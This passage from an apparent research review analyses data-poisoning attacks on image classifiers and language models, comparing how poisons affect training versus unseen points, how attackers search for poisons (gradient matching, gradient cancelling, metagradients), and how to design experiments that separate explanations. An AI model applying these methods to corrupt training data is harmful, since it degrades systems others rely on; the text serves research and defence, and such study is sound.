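$$\text{mem}(t)=\Pr[\text{correct at }t\mid t\text{ in training}]-\Pr[\text{correct at }t\mid t\text{ left out}]$$

If networks classify an image correctly 98% of the time when they have trained on it and 30% of the time when they haven't, the image's score is the difference, 0.68. Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data and, for every example, compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

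Examples with memorisation scores near 0 were often clearly typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of ImageNet examples scored at least 0.3, and 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 images scored above 0.25. Removing the high-scoring ImageNet examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by 2.6, so memorising the high-scoring examples was useful.

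The memorising happened mostly below the last layer. Feldman and Zhang took a network already trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on the random subsets. Only 38 images then scored above 0.25. The frozen layers had already placed memorised images close to others of their class. A poisoning experiment that freezes layers trained on the clean points would hide most of this mechanism.

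Later studies mostly agree on which examples score high. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), networks learned to add digits shown in images, and the digit 9 was rare. Among examples containing a 9, the ten most memorised each appeared exactly once in training. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) trained networks on data with 10% of the labels corrupted. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals, made the networks memorise the corrupted examples more consistently, so the strength of the effect depends on the architecture as well as the data.

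*APEX* (2026) warns against confusing unusual examples with mislabelled ones, since both get high memorisation scores but memorising them has different consequences. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that an attacker with access only to a model's outputs can craft inputs that score as highly memorised. Scores computed on a training set that may contain poison are therefore unreliable.

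### Does poisoning spare memorised points?

It seems natural that a poison would move memorised points least, because the network relies on their own labels most. Kernel regression gives a more mixed answer. There, the counterpart of the memorisation score is the leverage of $t$ multiplied by the error the model would make without it:

$$f(t)-f_{-t}(t)=h\,\big(y-f_{-t}(t)\big)$$

A training point's protection from a label-only poison depends only on its leverage $h$. A point with any leverage can score near 0 if a model trained on the rest of the data already predicts it correctly.

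Rare points tend to have high leverage, but their predictions are also easier to change. Suppose an attacker changes the label of one close neighbour from 1 to 0 under a smooth kernel with a ridge penalty of 0.1. Now $s$ is the variance that remains given every training point except $t$ and that neighbour.

| Point | $s$ | Fall as a non-member | Fall as a member | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
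| Typical, many neighbours | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 92% |
| Rare, few neighbours | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 55% |

Being in the training set helps the rare point far more than the typical training point, but the poison still moves the rare point more than five times as far. The poison would leave the rare point unmoved only if the network fit the training points with spikes, which hold both points at zero.

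Results on unseen inputs fit the first half of this account. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* found that images that networks classify inconsistently are usually easier to poison. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) considers the extreme case of $m$ possible inputs with unrelated labels, where a model can only memorise. The model needs on the order of $m$ clean examples to do well, and poisoning a share of the training set on the order of $1/m$ is enough to defeat any defence. If the training set is only just large enough to learn from, this share is a roughly fixed number of examples, however large $m$ is.

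The closest evidence on training points comes from Tramèr and colleagues, whose mislabelled copies made membership easier to detect, especially for the images where detection had been hardest. Networks trained without poison presumably classified those images much the same whether or not they had trained on them, which would mean the images had low memorisation scores. A poison can evidently create memorisation where there was little before by making the correct label an outlier, so scores from clean networks may be a poor guide to which points will resist poisoning.

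### How far a correct label reaches

Memorisation can make predictions on unseen inputs move more only if the correction is narrow compared with the distance from a training image to the nearest unseen ones. The memorisation score measures how much training on an example affects the prediction for that same example, not this distance. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates this effect from an example's influence on other examples.

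On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which training on a memorised image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs covered 888 test images, and removing the paired training images cut accuracy on these test images from 72% to 45%. This shows that memorising a label can affect predictions on similar unseen images. But at most 1,015 of the roughly 18,000 memorised images had an effect of 15 points or more on any test image. The network may have fitted the others without changing its predictions much on nearby inputs, or the test set, with only 100 images per class, may contain nothing similar enough to benefit.

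Near-duplicates help to separate these possibilities. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of a question-and-answer dataset. Training on an ordinary record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average (its self-influence), about nine times the effect of the next most influential record. For planted records with four near-duplicates, each differing by one token in the answer, self-influence fell to 0.50, and the most influential record had only about 1.3 times the influence of the next. In CIFAR-10, they found an image whose self-influence was 0.6680, while a near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681. They had searched for the most extreme case, but if the network had fitted a very narrow spike at the image, the image's self-influence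 would still have been clearly larger than the near-duplicate's influence.

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, tested how networks behave near their training images. They trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with 20% of the labels wrong. They then slightly degraded each training image by removing more and more fine detail, and checked whether the network still predicted the image's training label.

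In networks just large enough to fit every label, the loss rose quickly as the image changed, especially around images with wrong labels. Larger networks predicted the training label over a wide region around each image, even when the label was wrong. The pattern held for a standard residual network with data augmentation, although accuracy fell on the most degraded versions of the images.

This is strong evidence against spikes so narrow that a barely visible change to an image falls outside them, at least in large networks. It doesn't rule out a correction that covers degraded copies of one photograph but doesn't extend to another photograph. Gamba and colleagues deliberately made their copies close to the originals, and point out that such copies can't replace validation images. A large difference between a training image and a slightly altered one is more likely in a network near the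 threshold of fitting its training set.

Smooth fitting also lets poisoned labels affect predictions on unseen inputs. In another experiment, Gamba and colleagues corrupted 80% of the training labels in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. As the networks grew, test error in the untouched classes rose and then fell again, but in the corrupted classes it did not fall again. This suggests that larger networks extended the wrong labels to unseen images.

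### Data augmentation widens the correction

With data augmentation, the victim trains on altered versions of each image, such as random crops and mirror images, under the same label. In the kernel picture, this widens the spike around each training point because the correction has to hold for every version. Unseen images within the wider spike should then also be protected from the poison, which should shrink the gap between its effect on unseen images and its effect on training points.

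Membership tests, which try to identify the examples a network was trained on, give some evidence of this. In *Membership-Doctor* (2022), networks trained with augmentation revealed less about which images were in their training set than networks trained without it. An attacker recovered some of the lost information by also querying altered copies of each image, so training had affected the networks' outputs on those copies too. *Captured by Captions* (2025) studied CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with captions, and found that varying the captions in training reduced memorisation and improved performance.

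Li, Li and colleagues (2022) report less favourable results in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*. They trained 128 networks for each of a dozen methods and used random crops and flips for every network, so the comparison measures the effect of further changes. The rates below are the percentages of CIFAR-100 members detected when the test wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members.

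| Added to crops and flips | Members detected | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 70% |
| Random colour changes | 34% | 70% |
| Random wrong labels during training | 20% | 70% |
| Adversarial training | 69% | 51% |

Memorisation scores followed the same pattern. They stayed about the same with colour changes, fell with random wrong labels and generally rose with adversarial training. The rise is surprising because adversarial training trains the network to give the correct label across a whole neighbourhood of each training image. Yet the adversarially trained networks classified 99.5% of their training images correctly and only 51% of test images. Training for a correction that covers these neighbourhoods therefore doesn't ensure that it extends to test images.

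### Benign misfitting

Local effects can also make a model do worse on its training points than on fresh data. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) calls this benign misfitting when the model has lower test error but higher training error than a model that always outputs zero. It is the reverse of decoy parameters, which fit the training data but fail elsewhere.

Their model is linear regression with one informative direction, whose variance is $\gamma$, and $d$ nuisance directions with variance 1. A training input has informative coordinate $\sqrt\gamma$, a nuisance part of squared length $d$, and label 1. One gradient step of size $\eta$ from zero sets the weights to $\eta$ times this input. The two errors are then

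$$E_{\text{train}}=\big(\eta(\gamma+d)-1\big)^2,\qquad E_{\text{test}}=(\eta\gamma-1)^2+d\eta^2$$

On the training input, the nuisance part matches itself exactly and adds $\eta d$ to the prediction. On a fresh input, the noise is unrelated, so this contribution averages to zero. With $\gamma=81$ and $d=1{,}600$, the step that fits the training point exactly leaves a test error of 0.91, barely better than always outputting zero. The step that minimizes test error reduces it to 0.20 but has a training error of 246, because it predicts about 16.7 on the training point, where the label is 1.

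When the number of training points $n$ is well above $d/\gamma^2$ and well below $d/\gamma$, any linear predictor built from those points that predicts well on new inputs must fit the training points badly. For $\gamma=100$ and $d=50{,}000$, these thresholds are 5 and 500. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent with a large step size reaches such predictors. Training repeatedly on the same examples at that step size would usually be unstable.

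The analysis contains no poison, but we can add a wrong label. With ten training points, and $\gamma=81$ and $d=1{,}600$ as before, we take one gradient step on all ten, using the step size that is best for clean test data. We then change one label from 1 to −1 and repeat the step.

| Squared error | Clean | One label changed |
|---|---|---|
| The nine clean training points | 3.63 | 2.92 |
| Fresh inputs | 0.024 | 0.071 |

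The poison raises the loss on fresh inputs but lowers it on the clean training points. The correct answer at those training points is 1, and the wrong label pulled their predictions closer to it, from 2.90 to 2.71. Measured by loss, an attack tuned on these points would therefore have a negative gap. But their predictions fell by 0.20, the same as the average drop at a fresh input whose correct answer is also 1, so nothing kept the training predictions from moving.

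A negative gap can therefore arise this way only if training overshoots the labels. The image networks in the poisoning experiments described so far mostly trained for many epochs and fitted their clean training points closely, so there was little overshoot for a poison to correct.

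## Explanation four: the search for poisons is weak

The explanations so far attribute a negative gap to how the victim's model fits its training points. Another possible cause is that poisons exist that would greatly change the model's predictions on clean training points, but attackers' methods fail to find them.

A weak search can't make the gap clearly negative by itself, but it can remove the benefit of tuning that would otherwise outweigh a membership effect. With the kernel example's leverage of 0.83, the gap is positive only if tuning multiplies the effect by more than six. A weak search that triples the effect would leave the gap negative, and a better one that multiplies it by nine would make it positive, although the victim's model is equally resistant in both cases.

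### Where the search loses its signal

Most attacks improve a poison by following the gradient of the attacker's objective. If the objective is to raise the cross-entropy loss on a training point, this gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. For a well-fitted point this factor is close to zero, so the search gets almost no signal, even if a larger change to the poison would change the model's prediction on that point.

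Many attacks use only the gradient's direction, so a small gradient isn't always a problem. But when the attacker averages the loss over many training points, the few that the network fits badly can dominate the gradient. Suppose the attacker tunes on 1,000 points, and the network assigns the label a probability of 0.999 on 990 of them and 0.5 on the other ten. If all their log-odds are equally sensitive to the parameters, the ten uncertain points supply 83% of the gradient's weight.

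Other objectives avoid this. *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) describes a reversed cross-entropy loss, $-\log(1-p)$, which the attacker tries to minimize. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes on a point's log-odds.

| Attacker's objective | Push when $p=0.5$ | Push when $p=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the ordinary loss, $-\log p$ | 0.5 | 0.001 |
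| Lower the reversed loss, $-\log(1-p)$ | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Lower the log-odds directly | 1 | 1 |

Choosing a wrong class and pushing towards it works much like the reversed loss. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, note that the target's gradient is then large because the attacker has given it an incorrect label. The reversed loss also stops pushing once a prediction has flipped, whereas the ordinary loss keeps rewarding the attacker for making wrong predictions more wrong.

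The vanishing gradient is only partly a defect of the search, because a small shift in log-odds barely changes the loss of a confident prediction. The search failed only if a larger change was achievable and the gradient did not point towards it.

Researchers have also studied attacks on training points. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) includes a denial-of-service attack, which is meant to stop the model from converging on its training set. An attacker who tried to do this by starting from a well-fitted model and raising its average loss would face the problem described here.

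### How attackers search

Searching with influence estimates takes the least compute. The attacker takes one trained model, estimates how a small edit to each training example would change the objective, and makes the most useful edits. These estimates describe small changes around that model, so they may be wrong for a large change or a new training run.

Targeted gradient matching makes the poisons' average gradient point in a similar direction to the gradient of the target with a wrong label. If the two gradients matched throughout training, each step on the poisons would act like a step on the mislabelled target. But the gradients change as the model trains, so a match at one set of parameters may not last. Some attackers retrain the model several times during the search to update the match. Lu and colleagues also object that matching the direction doesn't control the size of the gradient,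 and that the method doesn't guarantee where the victim's training will end.

Their own method, gradient cancelling, starts from the destination. It refines the decoy-parameter approach of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. The attacker first damages a clean model by overwriting its parameters directly, within a limit on how far they can move. The attacker then looks for poisons that would make training stop at the damaged model, by minimising

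$$\tfrac12\big\lVert g_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,g_{\text{poison}}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples at the damaged parameters, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The expression is zero when the gradients cancel, as they must at decoy parameters. The attacker does not have to simulate a training run, but a victim who trains from scratch may still reach different parameters.

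In 2022, the same three researchers had published an attack that lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 1.1 points. Overwriting the network's parameters directly lowered it by 25 points, even though the parameters moved less. This gap led Lu and colleagues to ask whether poisoning attacks were badly optimised or whether an intrinsic barrier kept poisons from producing models like the overwritten one. Their results for a ResNet-18 with 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 support the first answer. The columns give the amount of poison relative to the clean data, and the entries are the points of test accuracy lost.

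| Attack | 3% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their 2022 attack | 5.5 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| Gradient matching | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Gradient cancelling | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |

### Metagradients through the whole training run

With a metagradient, the attacker doesn't have to guess the model's final parameters. The attacker trains a model on the current poison, measures its loss on held-out images, and works backwards through every training step to find how each poisoned example affected that loss. The attacker then adjusts the poison and repeats these steps. This method accounts for how later training affects early parameter changes, which an estimate made at one set of parameters leaves out.

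In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom and colleagues used this method for the attack mentioned earlier, which cut CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 92.4% to 78% by altering 1,000 of 40,000 training examples. In their comparison, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

This is much less than the 13.7 points in the table above, although the amounts of poison are similar. The networks and training procedures differed, and the limits on the poisoned images may have differed too. Lu and colleagues' main MNIST results come from poisoned images whose pixel values could fall outside the normal range. Clipping them to that range reduced the damage by 38% to 58%. Rankings of attacks therefore depend on what the attacker is allowed to do to an input as well as on the quality of the search.

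The metagradient result undermines the claim that neural networks inherently resist this kind of poisoning. Researchers had suspected such resistance because the attacks they tried lowered accuracy by only a few points. At least part of that apparent resistance came from the weakness of those attacks, since the metagradient attack did more than ten times as much damage with the same small budget. A better search might find even more damaging poisons.

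But these figures are all for test inputs. They show that earlier searches missed poisons that damage predictions on unseen images, and they don't show whether searches aimed at training points miss as much. If better searches mainly increased the damage to unseen inputs, the gap would become more negative.

Some searches also work well when the attacker aims at a single unseen image. For one target bird, Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks at each of three poisoning levels. At all three levels, the networks converged at the same rate and fitted the training set completely after about 50 epochs, but the margin between the target's "bird" and "dog" scores settled at a different value for each level. The attacker was pushing the bird towards a wrong class, so the vanishing gradient was not an obstacle. This search isn't weak in general, so weakness could explain a negative gap only if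 it were specific to training points or to objectives that average over many of them.

### How accurate are influence estimates?

Following a small parameter shift through training shows why influence estimates fail. Suppose a poison shifts one parameter early on. Each later step of gradient descent multiplies that shift by $1-\eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the curvature of the loss. With $\eta=0.1$ and $c=2$, the factor is 0.8, and about a tenth of the shift remains after ten steps. With $c=-0.5$, where the loss curves downwards, the factor is 1.05, and the shift grows about 130-fold in 100 steps.

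Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found strongly negative curvature in practice. In their ResNet experiments, the most negative value was about −5, far too negative for the usual penalty on weights to offset. They examined five doubtful assumptions behind influence estimates and found ways around four. The fifth is that a small change to the data produces a proportionally small change in the final parameters. This assumption fails as training continues, even when the runs with and without the change use the same random choices. They conclude that influence estimates can predict the effects of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, but not of retraining in general.

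That limit matters for *Infusion*, whose image attacks resumed training from a nearly finished network. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* notes that its edits had less effect on transformers and language models when training ran longer.

An influence function is meant to estimate what would happen if the victim left one example out and retrained. The inverse Hessian in the formula is often unusable for a neural network, so researchers commonly modify the Hessian to make it invertible. *Under the Influence* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that these modifications change what the function estimates. It also notes that influence estimates tend to miss the effects of groups of examples. Poisons usually work in groups, so an attacker who adds up individual estimates could miss combinations that matter.

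Randomness in training makes the estimates look even worse. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) report in *f-INE* that the same example can appear critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), a small network was trained on data about concrete. Removing one training example changed the output so little, compared with the noise between runs, that predicted and measured effects were almost uncorrelated. Averaging over many random seeds revealed a real relationship. An attacker who tests a poison on one or two runs may therefore discard a useful edit or keep a useless one.

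Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed this noise in *MAGIC* by fixing the random start and the order of the data. They asked how one particular model would have turned out if its training data had been different, and calculated the influence function exactly, as a metagradient with respect to the weight of each training example. To test the predictions, they removed random sets containing 1% of the training data and retrained. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

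These results complicate Schioppa and colleagues' conclusion, because MAGIC still relies on a first-order approximation. The difference may lie in the training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom require it to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the influence function only slightly. A first-order estimate can then stay accurate through an entire training run. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, but researchers can often adjust them to be.

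Estimates that accurately predict the effects of random deletions may not accurately predict the effects of poisons. The examples in a random 1% of the data push the model in many directions and partly cancel out, while an attacker chooses edits that push the same way. The attacker also usually won't know the victim's random seed and will have to average over several. The reported correlations are for predictions on test examples, so the estimates may not work as well for clean training points, where the loss gradient is often close to zero.

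Defenders run into related problems when they use influence estimates to trace a changed prediction back to the poison. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Δ-Influence* that two leading methods often failed to identify the poisoned examples, which in one experiment made up 125 of 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. They instead calculate each training example's influence on the affected test image, then give the image a random label, blur or rotate it, and calculate the influence again. The scores of poisoned examples drop consistently, while those of clean examples show no clear trend.

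Changing the label was essential. Li and colleagues say that it breaks the link between the poison and the test image. The vanishing gradient may also contribute. A successfully poisoned network gives the wrong label a high probability, so the loss for that label has a small gradient, while a random label produces a much larger one. If it does contribute, defenders and attackers both lose the signal because the gradient is small.

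In language models, influence estimates may be better at choosing which examples to alter than at predicting the effect of altering them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, measuring how often they declined questions that have no reliable answer. The researchers used influence estimates to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers as refusals increased how often the models declined, by much more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. Weak results from reweighting therefore don't show that an attacker can achieve little by changing the training data.

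### Poisons that overfit their tuned points

A search can also overfit the poison to the tuned points. If the poison's effect depends on details that other inputs don't share, it changes predictions on the tuned points more than on the others, which pushes the attack gap towards positive values.

Chen and colleagues studied this with photographs of 20 cars, each taken from about 100 angles. They first used gradient matching with a single photograph of a car as the target. The resulting poison worked well only on views close to that photograph. Testing the attack on that photograph alone would have made it look much stronger than it was.

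They then gave the attacker ten views of each car and measured success on the remaining views, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. They compared ordinary gradient matching with a version that matches the size of the target's gradient as well as its direction.

| Victim network | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet64 | 30% | 76% |
| VGG11 | 75% | 84% |
| ResNet-18 | 82% | 90% |
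| MobileNet-V2 | 67% | 82% |

Gradient size matters because the poisoned images in a clean-label attack have correct labels, so the network fits them easily and their gradients tend to be small. A poison's gradient can point in the right direction and still be too weak to overcome the clean data. Matching the size corrects this, and the benefit extended to views that the attacker never saw. A better search can therefore increase the effect on both tuned and unseen inputs without necessarily overfitting more, which makes it hard to predict how it would change the gap between them.

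Giving the attacker photographs of the car from more angles also raised the success rate on unseen angles. Digitally altering the known photographs did not, apparently because cropping or shifting an image does not show the car from another side. These results support the earlier suggestion that an attacker who tunes on thousands of varied training points would gain little from tuning, which makes a negative gap more likely.

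Poisons can also overfit to a particular training procedure. Direction-only matching succeeded 82% of the time on ResNet-18 when the attacker and the victim both used data augmentation, but 12% when only the attacker did. An experimenter who overlooks such a mismatch could find small effects on training points and attribute them to the network's resistance, although the poison might have worked under the procedure it was designed for.

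### Limits that no search can pass

Some poisons are hard to find, and others don't exist. The poison budget described earlier, a minimum amount of poison for reaching a given damaged model, comes from a result by Lu and colleagues. For a linear classifier with two classes, let $t$ be the log-odds that the damaged model gives to a clean training example's correct label. The amount of poison, relative to the clean data, must satisfy

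$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{1}{0.28}\times\text{average of }\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}$$

where the average runs over the clean training examples. A confident mistake has a very negative $t$ and adds a large amount to the average. A correct prediction subtracts a little. The constant 0.28 is the most that one poisoned example can contribute towards cancelling the clean data's pull along the direction of the damaged model's parameters. If the average is negative, there is no minimum and any amount of poison can be enough.

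The next table applies the formula to hypothetical models. In one column, every prediction on the training set has log-odds of 3 in favour of the chosen class, a probability of about 0.95. In the other, the log-odds are 0.3, a probability of about 0.57.

| Clean training points the damaged model gets wrong | Poison needed, confident model | Poison needed, uncertain model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No minimum | No minimum |
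| 10% | 57% | No minimum |
| 50% | 488% | 8% |

Mistakes on unseen inputs don't appear in the formula. As with decoy parameters, only mistakes on clean training points directly increase the amount of poison the attacker needs. A better search can't change that, which is evidence that weak attacks don't fully explain a negative gap.

The barrier restricts confident mistakes much more than uncertain ones. The attacker can lower the minimum by choosing a damaged model with smaller parameters, and therefore smaller log-odds, but the poisoned inputs must then be larger by the same factor to keep the same pull. A limit on pixel values can rule this out. Squared error has no minimum, because a poisoned example with an extreme enough input or label can pull arbitrarily hard.

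Each damaged model has its own poison threshold. For neural networks, meeting that threshold is necessary to produce the model but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues targeted a damaged ResNet-18 that had lost 21.7 points of test accuracy and had an estimated threshold of 129% poison. With only 3% poison, gradient cancelling could not produce that model but still lowered test accuracy by 13.7 points. Other damaged models may require less poison, so the metagradient attack doesn't contradict the theory.

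*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general theory, which considers the best possible learner against the best possible attacker. The attacker sees the training set and a target, then alters a share $\eta$ of the training examples. The results depend on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible way. Earlier work had shown that if one of these models is always right, the best learner's error is proportional to $d\eta$. If none is, the paper proves that the attacker can force an error about $\sqrt{d\eta}$ above that of the best model, up to logarithmic factors. With $d=10$ and $\eta=0.1\%$, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error is 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 above the best model's in the second.

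The square root comes from a problem in which the learner sees many tosses of a coin, some of them altered by the attacker, and has to guess one more. To do well without poisoning, the learner must switch from nearly always guessing tails to nearly always guessing heads as the coin's chance of heads rises from $\frac12-\sqrt\eta$ to $\frac12+\sqrt\eta$. That range contains about $1/\sqrt\eta$ intervals of width $2\eta$, so in at least one of them the learner's chance of guessing heads must rise by about $\sqrt\eta$. The attacker can make a coin at the middle of that interval look like one at either end by altering a share $\eta$ of the tosses.

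We can learn little from this theory about how far an attacker can move a neural network's predictions. A network that can fit any labels on its $n$ training inputs has a VC dimension of at least $n$. Altering one example then makes $d\eta$ at least 1, so the bound allows complete failure. Moreover, the guarantee is for a specially designed learner, which chooses a model at random, favouring those with low training loss. Chornomaz and colleagues draw the target afresh from the data distribution, so their bounds don't compare unseen inputs with training points.

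Finding the strongest poison can be hard even when the model is simple. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that finding the smallest set of label changes that flips a prediction is NP-complete for linear classifiers. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem in polynomial time, so a failed search is weak evidence that no poison exists.

Certification methods bound what any attacker within given limits could achieve. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) produces bounds that are always valid but may be too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* computes the true worst case, assuming the attacker knows every detail of training and the victim keeps the examples in the same order. If a model is small enough for this calculation, comparing the worst cases at a clean training point and an unseen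 input would remove any doubt about the quality of the search.

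## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Under all four explanations, a poison changes predictions on clean training points less than on unseen inputs. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter first has to isolate the effect of training on an input, which requires four groups of networks, trained with or without the poison and with or without that input. The table gives invented averages for one image, in log-odds of the correct class.

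| | Image left out | Image in training |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 6 | 8 |
| Poison | 1 | 5 |
| Fall caused by the poison | 5 | 3 |

The poison lowers the log-odds by 5 in networks that did not train on the image and by 3 in networks that did. The difference between the two poison effects is the protection that comes from training on the image:

$$\text{protection}=E_{\text{left out}}-E_{\text{in training}}=5-3=2$$

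This is the membership term from the earlier grid with its sign reversed. Both columns use the same image and the same poison, so differences in difficulty between images cancel out.

Each average needs many random seeds. If the log-odds vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1, then 64 networks in each of the four groups give a standard error of 0.25 for one image. Averaging over 250 images would reduce this to about 0.016 if their errors were independent, but the images share networks, so the true figure would be higher.

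Using the same networks for many targets reduces the number that must be trained. In *Truth Serum*, each network was trained on some targets and not on others. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 targets instead of 250, the results were similar, which suggests that the attacks did not interfere much with one another. An experimenter could calculate the protection directly from the same networks' log-odds.

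Chaudhari and colleagues use a similar scheme, and with their settings they need at most 112 networks to design the poisons, regardless of the number of targets. Averaging a target's confidence over eight networks instead of one raised their detection rate from 13.1% to 22.9%, but using 64 networks raised it only to 24.1%. Eight networks may therefore be enough to design a poison, even if measuring a small protection takes more.

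To measure the attack gap as well, the attacker could tune the poison on a random half of the candidate images while the victims train on an independently chosen random half. About a quarter of the images would then be used for both tuning and training, a quarter for tuning only, a quarter for training only, and a quarter for neither. Comparing these groups would separate the effect of tuning from the effect of training-set membership.

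### Why an ordinary training and test split is weaker

Comparing the poison's effects on the usual training and test sets would take less compute, because it requires only one clean network and one poisoned network. However, the two sets contain different images, and if the attacker tuned the poison on the training set, the comparison can't separate the effect of that tuning from the effect of an image being in the training set.

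Differences between images can hide the effect of membership in the training set. Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler membership test that applies a single confidence threshold to every image. Without poisoning, it found 0.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, no better than chance, whereas the test that compares each image with itself found 7%. With 16 mislabelled copies of each target, the simple test found 43%, because poisoning had brought the confidences of different images onto a similar scale. An ordinary train/test split is therefore least informative for clean networks, which are the baseline for measuring every poison effect.

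Large random samples reduce this problem, so an experimenter who can do only a few training runs could still use them to learn the sign of a large gap, but not its cause.

### What each explanation predicts

Even the crossed design shows only that membership matters. To find out why, the experimenter has to change something else and see whether the protection changes too. The table lists the results to expect if one explanation accounted for the whole difference. In every row except the first, the attacker designs separate poisons for members and non-members, because otherwise a weak search could hardly produce a difference.

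| Change to the experiment | Own label | High starting confidence | Local fit | Weak search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one fixed poison for both groups | Remains | Remains in probability | Remains | Disappears |
| Measure log-odds instead of probability | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Match the groups on clean confidence | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| Train with squared loss and measure scores | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Depends on the attacker's objective |
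| Raise the input's weight from zero | Grows gradually | Grows in probability only | Jumps at a small weight | Grows as the attacker's gradient shrinks |
| Test unseen inputs further away | Fades gradually | Follows confidence, not distance | Vanishes just outside the point | Follows confidence |
| Stop training early | Shrinks | Shrinks in probability | Nearly disappears | Shrinks |
| Strengthen the search | Remains | Shrinks once predictions flip | Remains | Shrinks or disappears |

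Real networks probably combine several causes, so the size of each change matters more than whether the protection disappears completely.

### Separating resistance from starting confidence

An experimenter can't use changes in probability to measure how much of the protection comes from starting confidence. In the example at the start of this section, the probability of the correct class falls by 0.27 when the image is left out of training and by 0.006 when it is included. If the network that trained on the image had kept its higher starting log-odds of 8 but fallen by the full 5, its probability would have dropped by about 0.05. It would have dropped by about the same amount if the network had started at 6 and fallen by 3. Either the higher start or the smaller fall accounts for most of the difference by itself, so the share assigned to each depends on which one the experimenter considers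 first. In log-odds, the higher start contributes nothing by itself, and the protection is the difference between falls of 5 and 3, which is 2.

The published experiment closest to matching on confidence used the CIFAR-10 images whose membership was hardest to detect. Poisoning separated two groups that had started out much the same. After choosing the images, Tramèr and colleagues repeated the test without poison on new networks, to guard against having picked images whose two averages agreed by chance and would differ in other networks. The result is strong evidence that starting confidence is not the only cause.

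The attacks on planes showed that matching different images on final confidence wouldn't be enough, so the experimenter would have to match them on stability during training. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports results for gradient matching on VGG-13, an older type of image network, with birds as the attacker's class. The success rate was 22% on the most stable images, 78% on intermediate ones and 100% on the least stable. A rough match on stability could therefore leave a large difference in success rates. The experimenter would also need to measure stability in networks that hadn't trained on the image, since training on an image makes its prediction look stable.

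Another test, which is only a proposal here, is to train the network with squared loss to output 1 for ships and 0 for everything else. Its score wouldn't flatten out near the correct answer, so equal shifts in score would appear equal. The squared error would still be misleading, because the same shift raises it more when the starting error is larger. If the poison increases the error by 0.3, the squared error rises by 0.12 from a starting error of 0.05 and by 0.27 from a starting error of 0.3.

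The simplest version of the experiment trains only the last layer, with squared loss and a ridge penalty, and poisons only labels. The experimenter can then use the inputs alone to calculate each training point's leverage, and therefore its expected protection, before running the attack. A mismatch between the expected and measured protection would suggest a mistake in the experiment. Once they agree, the experimenter can unfreeze more layers and see where the prediction starts to fail.

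### Separating a point's own label from a local fit

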